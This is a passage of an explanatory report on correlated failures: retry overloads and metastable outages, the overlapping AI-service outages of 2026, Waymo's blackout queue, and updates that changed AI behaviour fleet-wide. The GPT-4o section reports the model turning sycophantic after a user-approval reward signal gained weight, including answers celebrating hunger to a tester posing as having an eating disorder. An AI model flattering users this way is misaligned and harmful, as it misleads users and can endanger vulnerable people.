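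Suppose a server can answer C requests a second, D new requests arrive each second, and programs try each request m times before giving up. Once the queue is so long that every answer comes too late, programs send m × D requests a second. The overload continues as long as m × D is greater than C.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives an example of a server that can handle 300 requests a second (C) and receives 280 new ones (D). The server can normally handle this demand, but one retry per request raises the load to 560. Under the simple rule above, the server can then recover by itself only if new demand falls below 150 requests a second, or below 75 with three retries per request. Until then, it spends nearly all its time on requests that the senders have already abandoned.

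Metastable failures are rare but account for a good share of large outages. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, in which retries were the most common sustaining effect, appearing in more than half of the incidents. At least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable.

Effects other than retries can also sustain an overload. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes a common classification that divides sustaining effects into those that add work and those that reduce capacity. In the October outage, lease renewals added work and health checks reduced capacity.

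Jitter keeps retries from arriving at the same instant but doesn't reduce their number. Operators also need to cap retries or turn new requests away, as AWS eventually did. These measures matter more for agents than for people, because a person locked out of a chatbot may give up, while an agent's harness can keep retrying all night if its developer has set no limit.

### 3 September 2026: ChatGPT, Claude and Grok

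Three of the most widely used AI services had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026. The times below are in UTC and come from the companies' status records, as reported in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

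| Service | Errors began | Outage ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | 2 h 53 min |
| Grok | About 13:30 | 17:07 | 3 h 37 min |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 | 16:55 | 2 h 12 min |

All three had problems for about an hour and a half, although most Claude models had recovered by 15:25. Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google had not acknowledged an incident when CircleID reported on the outages that day.

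Anthropic called its outage an "infrastructure issue" and named no outside supplier. OpenAI blamed "a routing error", according to eWeek. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, mentioned Memphis in its statement and apologised to its "compute partners". None of the three companies linked its outage to the others.

A failure in a shared supplier's data centre or network could have disrupted several services. OpenAI had an outage of this kind six weeks earlier, on 23 July. OpenAI (2026) traced it to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, whose automatic protection against attacks then caused a second wave of disruption.

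The evidence for September is thinner. CircleID reports that AWS, Microsoft's Azure and the network company Cloudflare showed no major incidents on their public status pages. Grok's programming interface failed in the US but kept working in Europe, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok simultaneously hit by major outages*, so any shared fault was probably regional. The apology to "compute partners" suggests that SpaceXAI's fault affected other companies that use its machines. If Anthropic was one of them, a single fault could explain both the Claude and Grok outages, but this is conjecture.

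The services' different recovery times are weak evidence against a common cause, because AWS's own services recovered many hours apart after a single fault.

When one chatbot fails, some of its users try another and may overload it. This probably happened in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity failed on the same morning and Perplexity showed an error message about a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024).

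In September, ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude, which gave Claude's users plenty of time to switch to ChatGPT. But ChatGPT users saw "404" errors, which normally mean that a page cannot be found, according to an AI-generated summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). That fits a routing error better than an overload. However, a routing error can itself cause an overload, as in an incident OpenAI described where its own routing change sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity. OpenAI could settle whether a surge in traffic caused the September failure by publishing how many requests ChatGPT received between 13:23 and 14:43.

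### Illustration: how often chance alone would produce an overlap

Suppose two services fail independently over a period of T hours. One has n₁ outages of d₁ hours each, and the other has n₂ outages of d₂ hours. Two outages overlap if either begins during the other, so the expected number of overlaps is

n₁ × n₂ × (d₁ + d₂) / T

In January 2026 Anthropic logged 24 incidents averaging 3.7 hours and OpenAI logged 14 averaging 3.2 hours, according to IsDown's *AI systems status report January 2026* (2026). Chance alone would produce about 3.1 overlaps in the month's 744 hours (24 × 14 × 6.9 / 744, where 6.9 is the sum of the two average lengths).

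For three services, the last outage has to begin while the other two are in progress. The expected number is

n₁ × n₂ × n₃ × (d₁d₂ + d₁d₃ + d₂d₃) / T²

The company behind Grok logged no incidents that January, so the table uses an assumed rate of one 3.6-hour Grok outage a month. The bottom row uses figures from Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, which reports about eight hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude over 90 days. The assumed outage lengths in that row are two hours for ChatGPT and three for Claude.

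| What counts as an outage | Claude and ChatGPT overlap | All three overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Every incident logged in January | Every 10 days | Every 4 years |
| Claude's 5 major incidents, all 14 of OpenAI's | Every 7 weeks | Every 18 years |
| Downtime in the 90-day figures | Every 6 years | Every 950 years |

The answer depends mostly on what counts as an outage. The middle row fits 3 September best, because the status records list Claude's incident as major and ChatGPT's as minor.

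The 18-year estimate is probably too long, because the formula spreads outages evenly over the week. Heavy use and software changes tend to come in working hours, and Claude's errors began at 9:23 a.m. New York time on a Thursday. If all outages fell in the busiest quarter of the week, three-way overlaps would be 16 times as frequent, or about one every 14 months. Working hours would then be a weak common cause, even without a shared fault. People would also have noticed an overlap among three other services, and six services make 20 possible groups of three.

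The seven-minute gap between Claude's failure and Grok's is harder to attribute to chance. Under the middle row's assumptions, the two would start failing that close together by chance about once in 54 years, or once in 14 years if all outages fell in the busiest quarter of the week. These figures somewhat overstate how surprising the gap is, because the seven-minute window was chosen after the outages happened. Still, a link between Claude and Grok looks more plausible than one that includes ChatGPT.

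None of these figures is the probability that the September overlap was a coincidence. Calculating that would also require knowing how often a shared fault disrupts these services, which nobody has published. Knowing which component failed at each company, and whether that component's other customers lost service at the same moment, would be better evidence.

### The US outages of November 2026

Two months later, a run of failures in the US led many people to suspect AI. Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped takeoffs nationwide the next day. On 16 November, customers had trouble with JPMorgan Chase's banking services, and United Airlines briefly delayed departures. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing, according to *Why the internet suddenly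 broke all at once* (Walker, 2026).

The organisations gave separate causes. Chase blamed an internal software bug, and United cited an unspecified technology problem. The FAA attributed its failure to a flood of data from two sites (Halldale, *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). Early findings pointed to a contractor updating old equipment at a remote location (Berger and Rose, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*, 2026). The ground stop delayed more than 10,000 flights. Officials saw no sign of a cyberattack or a connection with Microsoft's outage (Konkel, *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop*, 2026).

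Microsoft's outage lasted almost 24 hours and resembled Amazon's. Microsoft (2026) blames a hidden defect in the configuration of the gateway servers that connect users to their mailboxes. A fix in July had introduced the defect. On 12 November, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams meeting service had moved to these gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal, but it triggered the defect.

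The maintenance had removed 14% of gateway capacity, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more traffic. When servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic to others with the same defect, and over 80% of the affected gateways failed. A Microsoft executive wrote in a post, quoted in ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026), that servers that came back were "immediately overwhelmed by waiting traffic".

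Whether that week was unusual depends on the measure. Walker reports that Downdetector, a site where people report faults, received nearly six million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But the previous 30 days had only three major outages, compared with a typical five. These figures are compatible because a single failure of a popular email service produces many reports. Outages also cluster fairly often by chance. If three fall at random within 30 days, there is about a 14% chance that all three fall within seven days of one another.

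Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common. Fong-Jones said they were a decades-old kind of cascading failure and had nothing to do with AI-written code. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, was more worried that companies are removing tests and safeguards to work faster.

Other experts say AI may contribute to outages indirectly. AI models can find and exploit security flaws very quickly, so organisations are rushing to update old software, and each update can break something. AI also helps engineers write code faster than their colleagues can review it.

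This kind of influence would be hard to see in any single incident, because investigators would find a different bug each time. If AI doubles the number of software changes and the same share of them cause outages, outages double even though AI's code is no worse than people's. Comparing outages per thousand changes with the total number of outages would help to show whether outages rose because the code got worse or because there were more changes, but companies rarely publish how many changes they make.

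## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025: stalled robotaxis and too few human operators

Requests for help can overload people much as retries can overload a server. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis in the city. Some stopped at dark intersections to wait for an answer from remote staff, who could not keep up with the requests.

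The cars ran the same driving software, followed the same rule about when to ask for help, and relied on the same group of human operators to answer. The blackout caused many cars to send the same kind of request at once.

### How the cars came to wait

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. Assistants advise the car but do not steer it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

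Waymo (2026) gave the following times in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic lights are dark. Waymo's cars cross these intersections without notable trouble. |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down. |
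| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the removal of cars from the streets. |

The filing does not explain why the surge came five hours after the first lights failed. More lights may have gone out during the afternoon. Darkness may also have made intersections harder to judge, since the sun sets shortly before 5 p.m. in late December.

### Stops, cars and delayed ambulances

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

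Some reports give the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the SFCTA, San Francisco's transport authority, both mention more than 1,500 robotaxis, but Waymo had only 829 cars in the area at any point during those 11 hours. They made an average of 1.9 long stops each. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) correctly reports nearly 1,600 "vehicle stoppages".

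The number of stops is a rough measure of the failure. Waymo points out that it includes cars held up by congestion or by other drivers. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been at most 23 for every 100 crossings. But a two-minute stop and an hour-long stop each count once, and Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

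Waymo told KQED that people had to retrieve 62 cars, while the SFCTA counts at least 63. Some of these cars were parked out of the way of traffic. First responders moved two cars.

The SFCTA reported that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

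Two months before these details came out at a city hearing, a Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The number was small compared with 7,000 crossings, but one blocked ambulance can do more harm than hundreds of short delays, so the share of crossings that went well is a poor measure of the worst consequences.

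### Seventy operators on duty

KQED also reported that Waymo "employs" 70 remote operators for its fleet of about 3,000 cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives 70 as the approximate number on duty worldwide at any given time. Assistants typically work nine-hour shifts, so the total staff must be much larger. If each works five shifts a week, it takes about 260 people to keep 70 on duty around the clock.

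The wait for help depends on how many operators are on duty, and 70 on duty works out to about 43 cars per operator. But the staffing figure dates from February 2026 and covers every city that Waymo serves. Operators also answer only the types of request for which they have passed a test, according to a letter from Waymo that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published. The number who could help at a dark intersection on the night of the blackout may therefore have been well below 70.

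The day's total of 7,000 crossings does not explain the overload. If the cars made all of them in the six hours before Waymo suspended service, they averaged about 19 a minute. Ten operators could have handled that rate even if every crossing had needed a 30-second answer. So there was probably a sharp peak in requests, or answers took much longer than usual, or requests about other problems filled the queue, or few operators were available.

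Waymo could settle this by publishing the number of requests per minute and how long each one took. It told Senator Edward J. Markey that the frequency of requests was confidential and that the number was not material to understanding how well its cars drive. Without that number, nobody can work out how a fleet will cope with a blackout, though it may not matter for one car on an ordinary day. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Markey's office, all seven companies he asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

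### Why the safeguard worked for one car but not for hundreds

A small group of people can support thousands of cars because the cars normally need help at different times. One car might meet a blocked lane in Phoenix an hour before another meets a confusing construction site in San Francisco. Each exchange typically lasts seconds, so the assistant is soon free to help another car. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers.

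This arrangement depends on requests being independent, and in a blackout they are not. The cars were also designed to wait for an answer in this situation, so a slow reply left them stopped at the intersection.

A simple queue shows how quickly this can go wrong. All of the following numbers are invented:

- 400 cars are in the area without power.
- 20 operators can answer their requests, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute.
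- On an ordinary day each car sends a request every 20 minutes, which makes 20 a minute.
- During the blackout each moving car sends one every 5 minutes, which makes 80 a minute at first.

On the ordinary day, half the operators are busy on average. If requests arrive at random, fewer than 1% have to wait for a free operator.

During the blackout, requests exceed capacity by 40 a minute, so the backlog starts to grow by 40 cars a minute. The growth then slows because a waiting car sends no new requests. When w cars are waiting, the others send (400 − w)/5 requests a minute, and the backlog grows by

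(400 − w)/5 − 40 = 40 − w/5

cars a minute. It stops growing at w = 200.

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.9 minutes |
| 5 | 126 | 3.2 minutes |
| 10 | 173 | 4.3 minutes |
| 20 | 196 | 4.9 minutes |

The queue stops growing only because half of the cars are stopped. The operators can keep 200 cars moving, and every car beyond that number adds one to the queue. With 500 cars, 300 would be waiting. Taking 200 of the original 400 cars off the road would therefore help as much as doubling the number of operators, and a company can probably do it sooner than it can find 20 more trained operators.

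The example has more long stops than the real event, and in less time. It would produce more than 2,000 stops of over two minutes in the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension, whereas Waymo logged 1,593 such stops in 11 hours.

In another respect it is too optimistic, because it assumes that a car can leave as soon as it gets an answer. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that photographs from that day show some robotaxis blocking others. The order of the answers then matters, because if ten cars are stuck behind one, answering the ten first frees none of them. Smith suspected that companies have poor systems for sorting requests when there are too many to answer, and that this could make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would. Waymo later told the city that it had created a kind of triage for operational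 problems.

### Who or what was at fault

Fortune reports that Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He did not think the cars' software had failed, but he thought the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

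Waymo's own timeline supports part of this criticism. The company knew by 3 p.m. that the outage was serious enough to affect its buildings, and it kept carrying passengers for 55 minutes after the surge began. In the example above, more than 100 cars are waiting after five minutes. But Waymo's cars had coped with dark signals all afternoon, so the case for stopping at noon is much clearer in hindsight, and suspending rides does not free a car that is already stuck.

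Smith criticizes the design of the cars. A level 3 automated driving system relies on a person to take over when it reaches its limits, while a level 4 system can bring the car to a safe state, called a minimal risk condition, without a person. Smith argues that a car is properly level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help. If it simply pauses in a lane of traffic where a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the better label. He has pushed for years for a minimum standard for minimal risk conditions, so that a company cannot treat every stop as safe.

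Waymo told Markey that a car that loses contact with remote assistance can drive on and find a suitable place to pull over. That fallback doesn't cover a car that is still connected but gets no answer, which seems to have happened to many cars during the blackout.

A limit on waiting time would cover this case too. A car could treat two minutes without a response as a lost connection and pull over if that was safe. A car in the middle of a crowded intersection may have nowhere to go, so it would be more useful for the car to decide before it enters.

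Some cars may have lost contact altogether because the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo blames the backlog and has not said how many cars lost their connection.

### Waymo's reply and its fleet-wide update

Waymo apologised to the city for the disruption and took responsibility for the communication failures. It told the state regulator that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals correctly, and did not accept that they had a general problem with them. In its view, the event raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules.

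Waymo changed the software across its fleet and can now mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there use that information to cross intersections with dark signals more decisively. Wang reports that Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said these cars do not need to contact remote assistance. Staff also get an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

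This update addresses the cause of the queue. In the example above, halving the requests per car would stop the backlog from growing without adding operators. The update also removes a human check from every car in the region at once, so any weakness in how the software judges a dark intersection would matter more. The loss may be small, because operators make mistakes too. *Remote Back Seat Operators* describes a case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an operator gave it incorrect information.

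Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for large incidents, but at the hearing it could not say how many people it had added. City supervisors therefore could not judge how large a surge the company could now handle.

### California's 30-second rule

In 2024, California passed a law about calls from first responders to driverless car companies, but it took effect only on 1 July 2026, six months after the blackout. *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024) requires these companies to run a dedicated emergency phone line and answer within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the situation of all the company's cars on public roads and be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Each car must also have a two-way voice link, also answered within 30 seconds.

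The dispatcher waited 53 minutes, far longer than the 30 seconds the law now allows. But this limit applies only to calls from emergency officials, not to requests from the cars themselves. A company could answer every call from the fire department in ten seconds while hundreds of its cars waited half an hour for confirmation. If the same people handled both, meeting the limit could make the cars wait longer.

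Even if a remote operator answers promptly, the stalled car may still block the road. Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told the hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car, according to KQED. Firefighters then have to move it themselves.

Another part of the law may help more in a large emergency. An official can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must pass this instruction to its fleet within two minutes. One message can therefore redirect hundreds of cars without a separate conversation about each one. But the two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction, and a car stuck behind other cars cannot carry it out.

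The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes wider rules that set standards for remote staff, require companies to report immobilised cars, and let the department limit a fleet's size or the weather in which it operates. Just after the blackout, Missy Cummings of George Mason University had called for regulation of remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The department's summary of the rules mentions licences and training for remote staff, but no limit on how long a car may wait for them.

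### Fireworks in July and floods in November

On 4 July 2026, three days after the 30-second rule took effect, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco, as crowds left a fireworks display while the Golden Gate Bridge was closed. Some ran out of power, and some needed towing. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and said it affected "several" of its cars, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

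The December update could not have helped much here, because it dealt with dark traffic lights and these cars were stuck in a jam. Many people in the area also lost mobile phone service. Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that even with working connections a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at once. Nobody has published how many of the cars were waiting for an assistant, so it is unclear whether a queue formed as it had in December. Human drivers were stuck too, but none of them could send a whole fleet into the same jam. Waymo knew the date of the fireworks in advance, as with the calendar events described earlier, and could have kept most of its cars away.

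The company acted sooner when storms came in November 2026. Heavy rain flooded streets on the 18th, and several robotaxis caused jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). One stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few open lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Waymo suspended service at around 11 a.m. By Waymo's account, it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*).

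Five days later, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, Waymo preemptively stopped its service across the San Francisco Bay Area because of forecasts of severe storms and very high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

These pauses follow Koopman's advice and should shorten the queue for operators, since a car kept at the depot never needs one. They are weaker evidence that the fleet itself copes better, because Waymo has not published the number of requests or long stops for July or November, and a flooded street affects fewer cars than a blackout across a third of the city. Pausing early also requires a forecast. Waymo announced the 23 November pause a day ahead, but an earthquake or another substation fire would happen without warning, when its cars were already on the road.

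## Updates that changed the behaviour of an AI model for all its users

Waymo responded to the blackout by changing the software in all its cars. Companies that run chatbots and coding agents routinely release similar changes, and a single one can alter how a model behaves for all its users. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter its users and agree with them too readily. In March and April 2026 Anthropic made three changes that left Claude Code, its programming agent, worse at programming. Both services stayed online, so neither problem looked like an outage. The companies took days or weeks to recognise and fix faults that many users could see.

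### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

OpenAI trains its chat models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Such feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery.

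In an invented example, an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 7.2 to 6.6. At 70%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 6.9 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, attributed the problem simply to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI was later less sure that there was a single cause. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought the combination might have made the model sycophantic.

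### What the testers noticed

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. An A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users, also looked good. Some expert testers were concerned about the model's tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for a while but did not require updates to pass a test for it before release.

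A larger A/B test would not have solved the problem, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks. If users reward flattery, including more of them in the test only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. CrowdStrike's validator failed for a similar reason, since it relied on the same false assumption as the file it was checking.

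OpenAI released the update despite expert testers' unease because the users who tried it had liked it. It later described this as "the wrong call", which is easier to say in hindsight. Expert testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine. OpenAI did not say how often this happens, so outsiders cannot tell how strong a warning the testers' unease was.

The dates below come from OpenAI's second account, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, CTV News' *ChatGPT update pulled for overly supportive behaviour* and MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

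| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update. |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete. OpenAI tells users about "subtle changes" to the model's responses. |
| Sunday 27 April | Chief executive Sam Altman calls the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night, OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version. |
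| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the previous version back. OpenAI is still restoring it for paying users. |

OpenAI took its first countermeasure about three days after the release began, and withdrew the update after about five. It monitored early use for the two days after the release, but by then every user had the new version.

### Three faults in Claude Code

Anthropic's faults were in the harness, not the models' parameters. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

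| Change | Introduced in 2026 | Reversed or fixed | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less thinking by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Deletion of old reasoning after a break | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Limits on the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model thinks. In February Anthropic set the default to high for a new model, Opus 4.6, but some users found that the program thought for so long that it seemed frozen. Anthropic lowered the default to medium after its tests showed that this gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, so the company's choice still determined how most copies worked. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default.

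On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for some ChatGPT settings and accidentally shortened it for "Extended" too, a setting users choose when they want more thinking. It corrected the mistake on 4 February.

Anthropic tried to make sessions cheaper to resume by deleting old reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. After an hour's break, the processed text that Anthropic stores for reuse is gone, and its servers have to process the conversation again. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once at that point to shorten the conversation.

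A bug repeated the deletion at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block of reasoning. A message sent while the model was using a tool counted as a new turn, so the model lost even the reasoning behind its current job. It kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated deletions also prevented the servers from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

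Anthropic introduced the length limits with Opus 4.7, which was wordier than its predecessor. It told the model to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the limits.

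### Why users noticed before Anthropic found the causes

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March and had fixed all the problems by 20 April. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms users reported varied widely with the dates of their sessions and the features they used. The reasoning bug constantly affected users who often resumed old sessions, but never those who only started new ones. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in complaints, because users also complain when nothing has changed.

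The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed its thinking, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

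Idle sessions are routine for some users, although Anthropic described them as a "corner case". Willison (2026), a software developer, had 11 of them open after reading the company's explanation and estimated spending more time prompting in such sessions than in recently started ones. A test that opens a new session, sets a task and scores the result cannot trigger this bug, which occurred when users returned to a session after a break, such as lunch.

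Anthropic credited users who sent feedback or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce. It also had its models review the faulty code again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

### Illustration: how many tasks it takes to see a small drop

Suppose a coding agent completes 80% of its tasks and a change lowers this to 77%. If a tester runs 100 tasks with each version, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 5.8 percentage points, almost twice the size of the drop. The worse version will match or beat the better one about a third of the time.

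The number of tasks needed with each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The factor of 7.85 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Here n is about 2,900. Somebody who gives the agent 20 tasks a day would need almost five months with each version.

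A severe fault in a few sessions can produce the same small drop in the average. If 10% of sessions resume after a break, and a bug lowers the success rate in those from 80% to 50%, the overall rate again falls to 77%. A tester who compared just the resumed sessions would need only about 36 with each version to detect the drop. Anthropic had plenty of data but did not know which sessions to compare.

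A fault at Anthropic in August 2025 at first affected an even smaller share of requests. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company began sending 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. Even if all of those requests had failed, an 80% success rate would have dropped by only 0.64 percentage points, and a tester would have needed about 62,000 tasks with each version to detect that. More than three weeks later, a routine change to how Anthropic divided traffic made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests.

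A company with millions of users can quickly collect 62,000 tasks, but it often cannot tell whether a task succeeded. It sees clicks and complaints, which also change when new customers arrive or people start using the model for different work.

### Harm without a running total

Senior staff at Knight Capital noticed large positions as soon as the market opened. A trading firm's losses appear in its own accounts, but nobody keeps a similar record of bad advice or of slightly worse code in thousands of separate projects.

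The harm from GPT-4o's flattery happened in private conversations. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT answered with lines that celebrated hunger, and a user who really had an eating disorder might well have clicked thumbs-up.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 100,000 had acted on a harmful answer, that would have been 5,000 people, but the company's overall figures would hardly have changed. Slow detection therefore doesn't show that these faults did little harm. There is no published estimate of how many people acted on a harmful answer.

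OpenAI can react faster when a fault affects something it already measures. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automatic monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. In April, OpenAI had no similar measure for flattery.

### One repair for every copy

Once OpenAI understood the problem with GPT-4o, it could fix every copy from one place. On Sunday night it gave the model new instructions, which reduced much of the flattery. Restoring the old version then took around 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. After CrowdStrike's faulty update, by contrast, customers had to send people to repair individual machines. Correcting a habit of flattery in a thousand human advisers would take a thousand separate conversations, and some of the advisers would probably start flattering people again.

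A bad repair is dangerous because it also reaches every user. Anthropic's three changes all addressed real problems: long waits, the cost of resuming sessions, and wordy answers. Anthropic tested the limits on answer length for weeks, and they still made the agent worse. OpenAI had at most a few days to write and test its emergency instructions. They seem to have worked, but a mistake in them would have affected everyone too.

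Repairs to a harness can be more precise than repairs to a model. Anthropic could delete just one line of its instructions. OpenAI had combined many adjustments in a single set of parameters, so it withdrew the entire update, presumably including the improvements to memory and scientific problem-solving it announced on 25 April.

Neither kind of repair undoes what users have already done. Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers, which restored some of their allowance, but subscribers still had to find and correct any bad code themselves.

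Both companies changed their procedures. OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good. Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's instructions more broadly, and said that more of its staff would use the public version. It also planned longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable.

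OpenAI is still using central updates to reduce flattery. On 29 October 2026 it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give shorter and less flattering answers, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The change covered free users, subscribers to the cheaper Go plan and people who had not signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the backup model they use after reaching their message limit. OpenAI's notice gave no measurements of flattery before or after the change, so users have to judge it from their own conversations, which is also how they discovered the original problem.

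## Experiments on whether language models make the same mistakes

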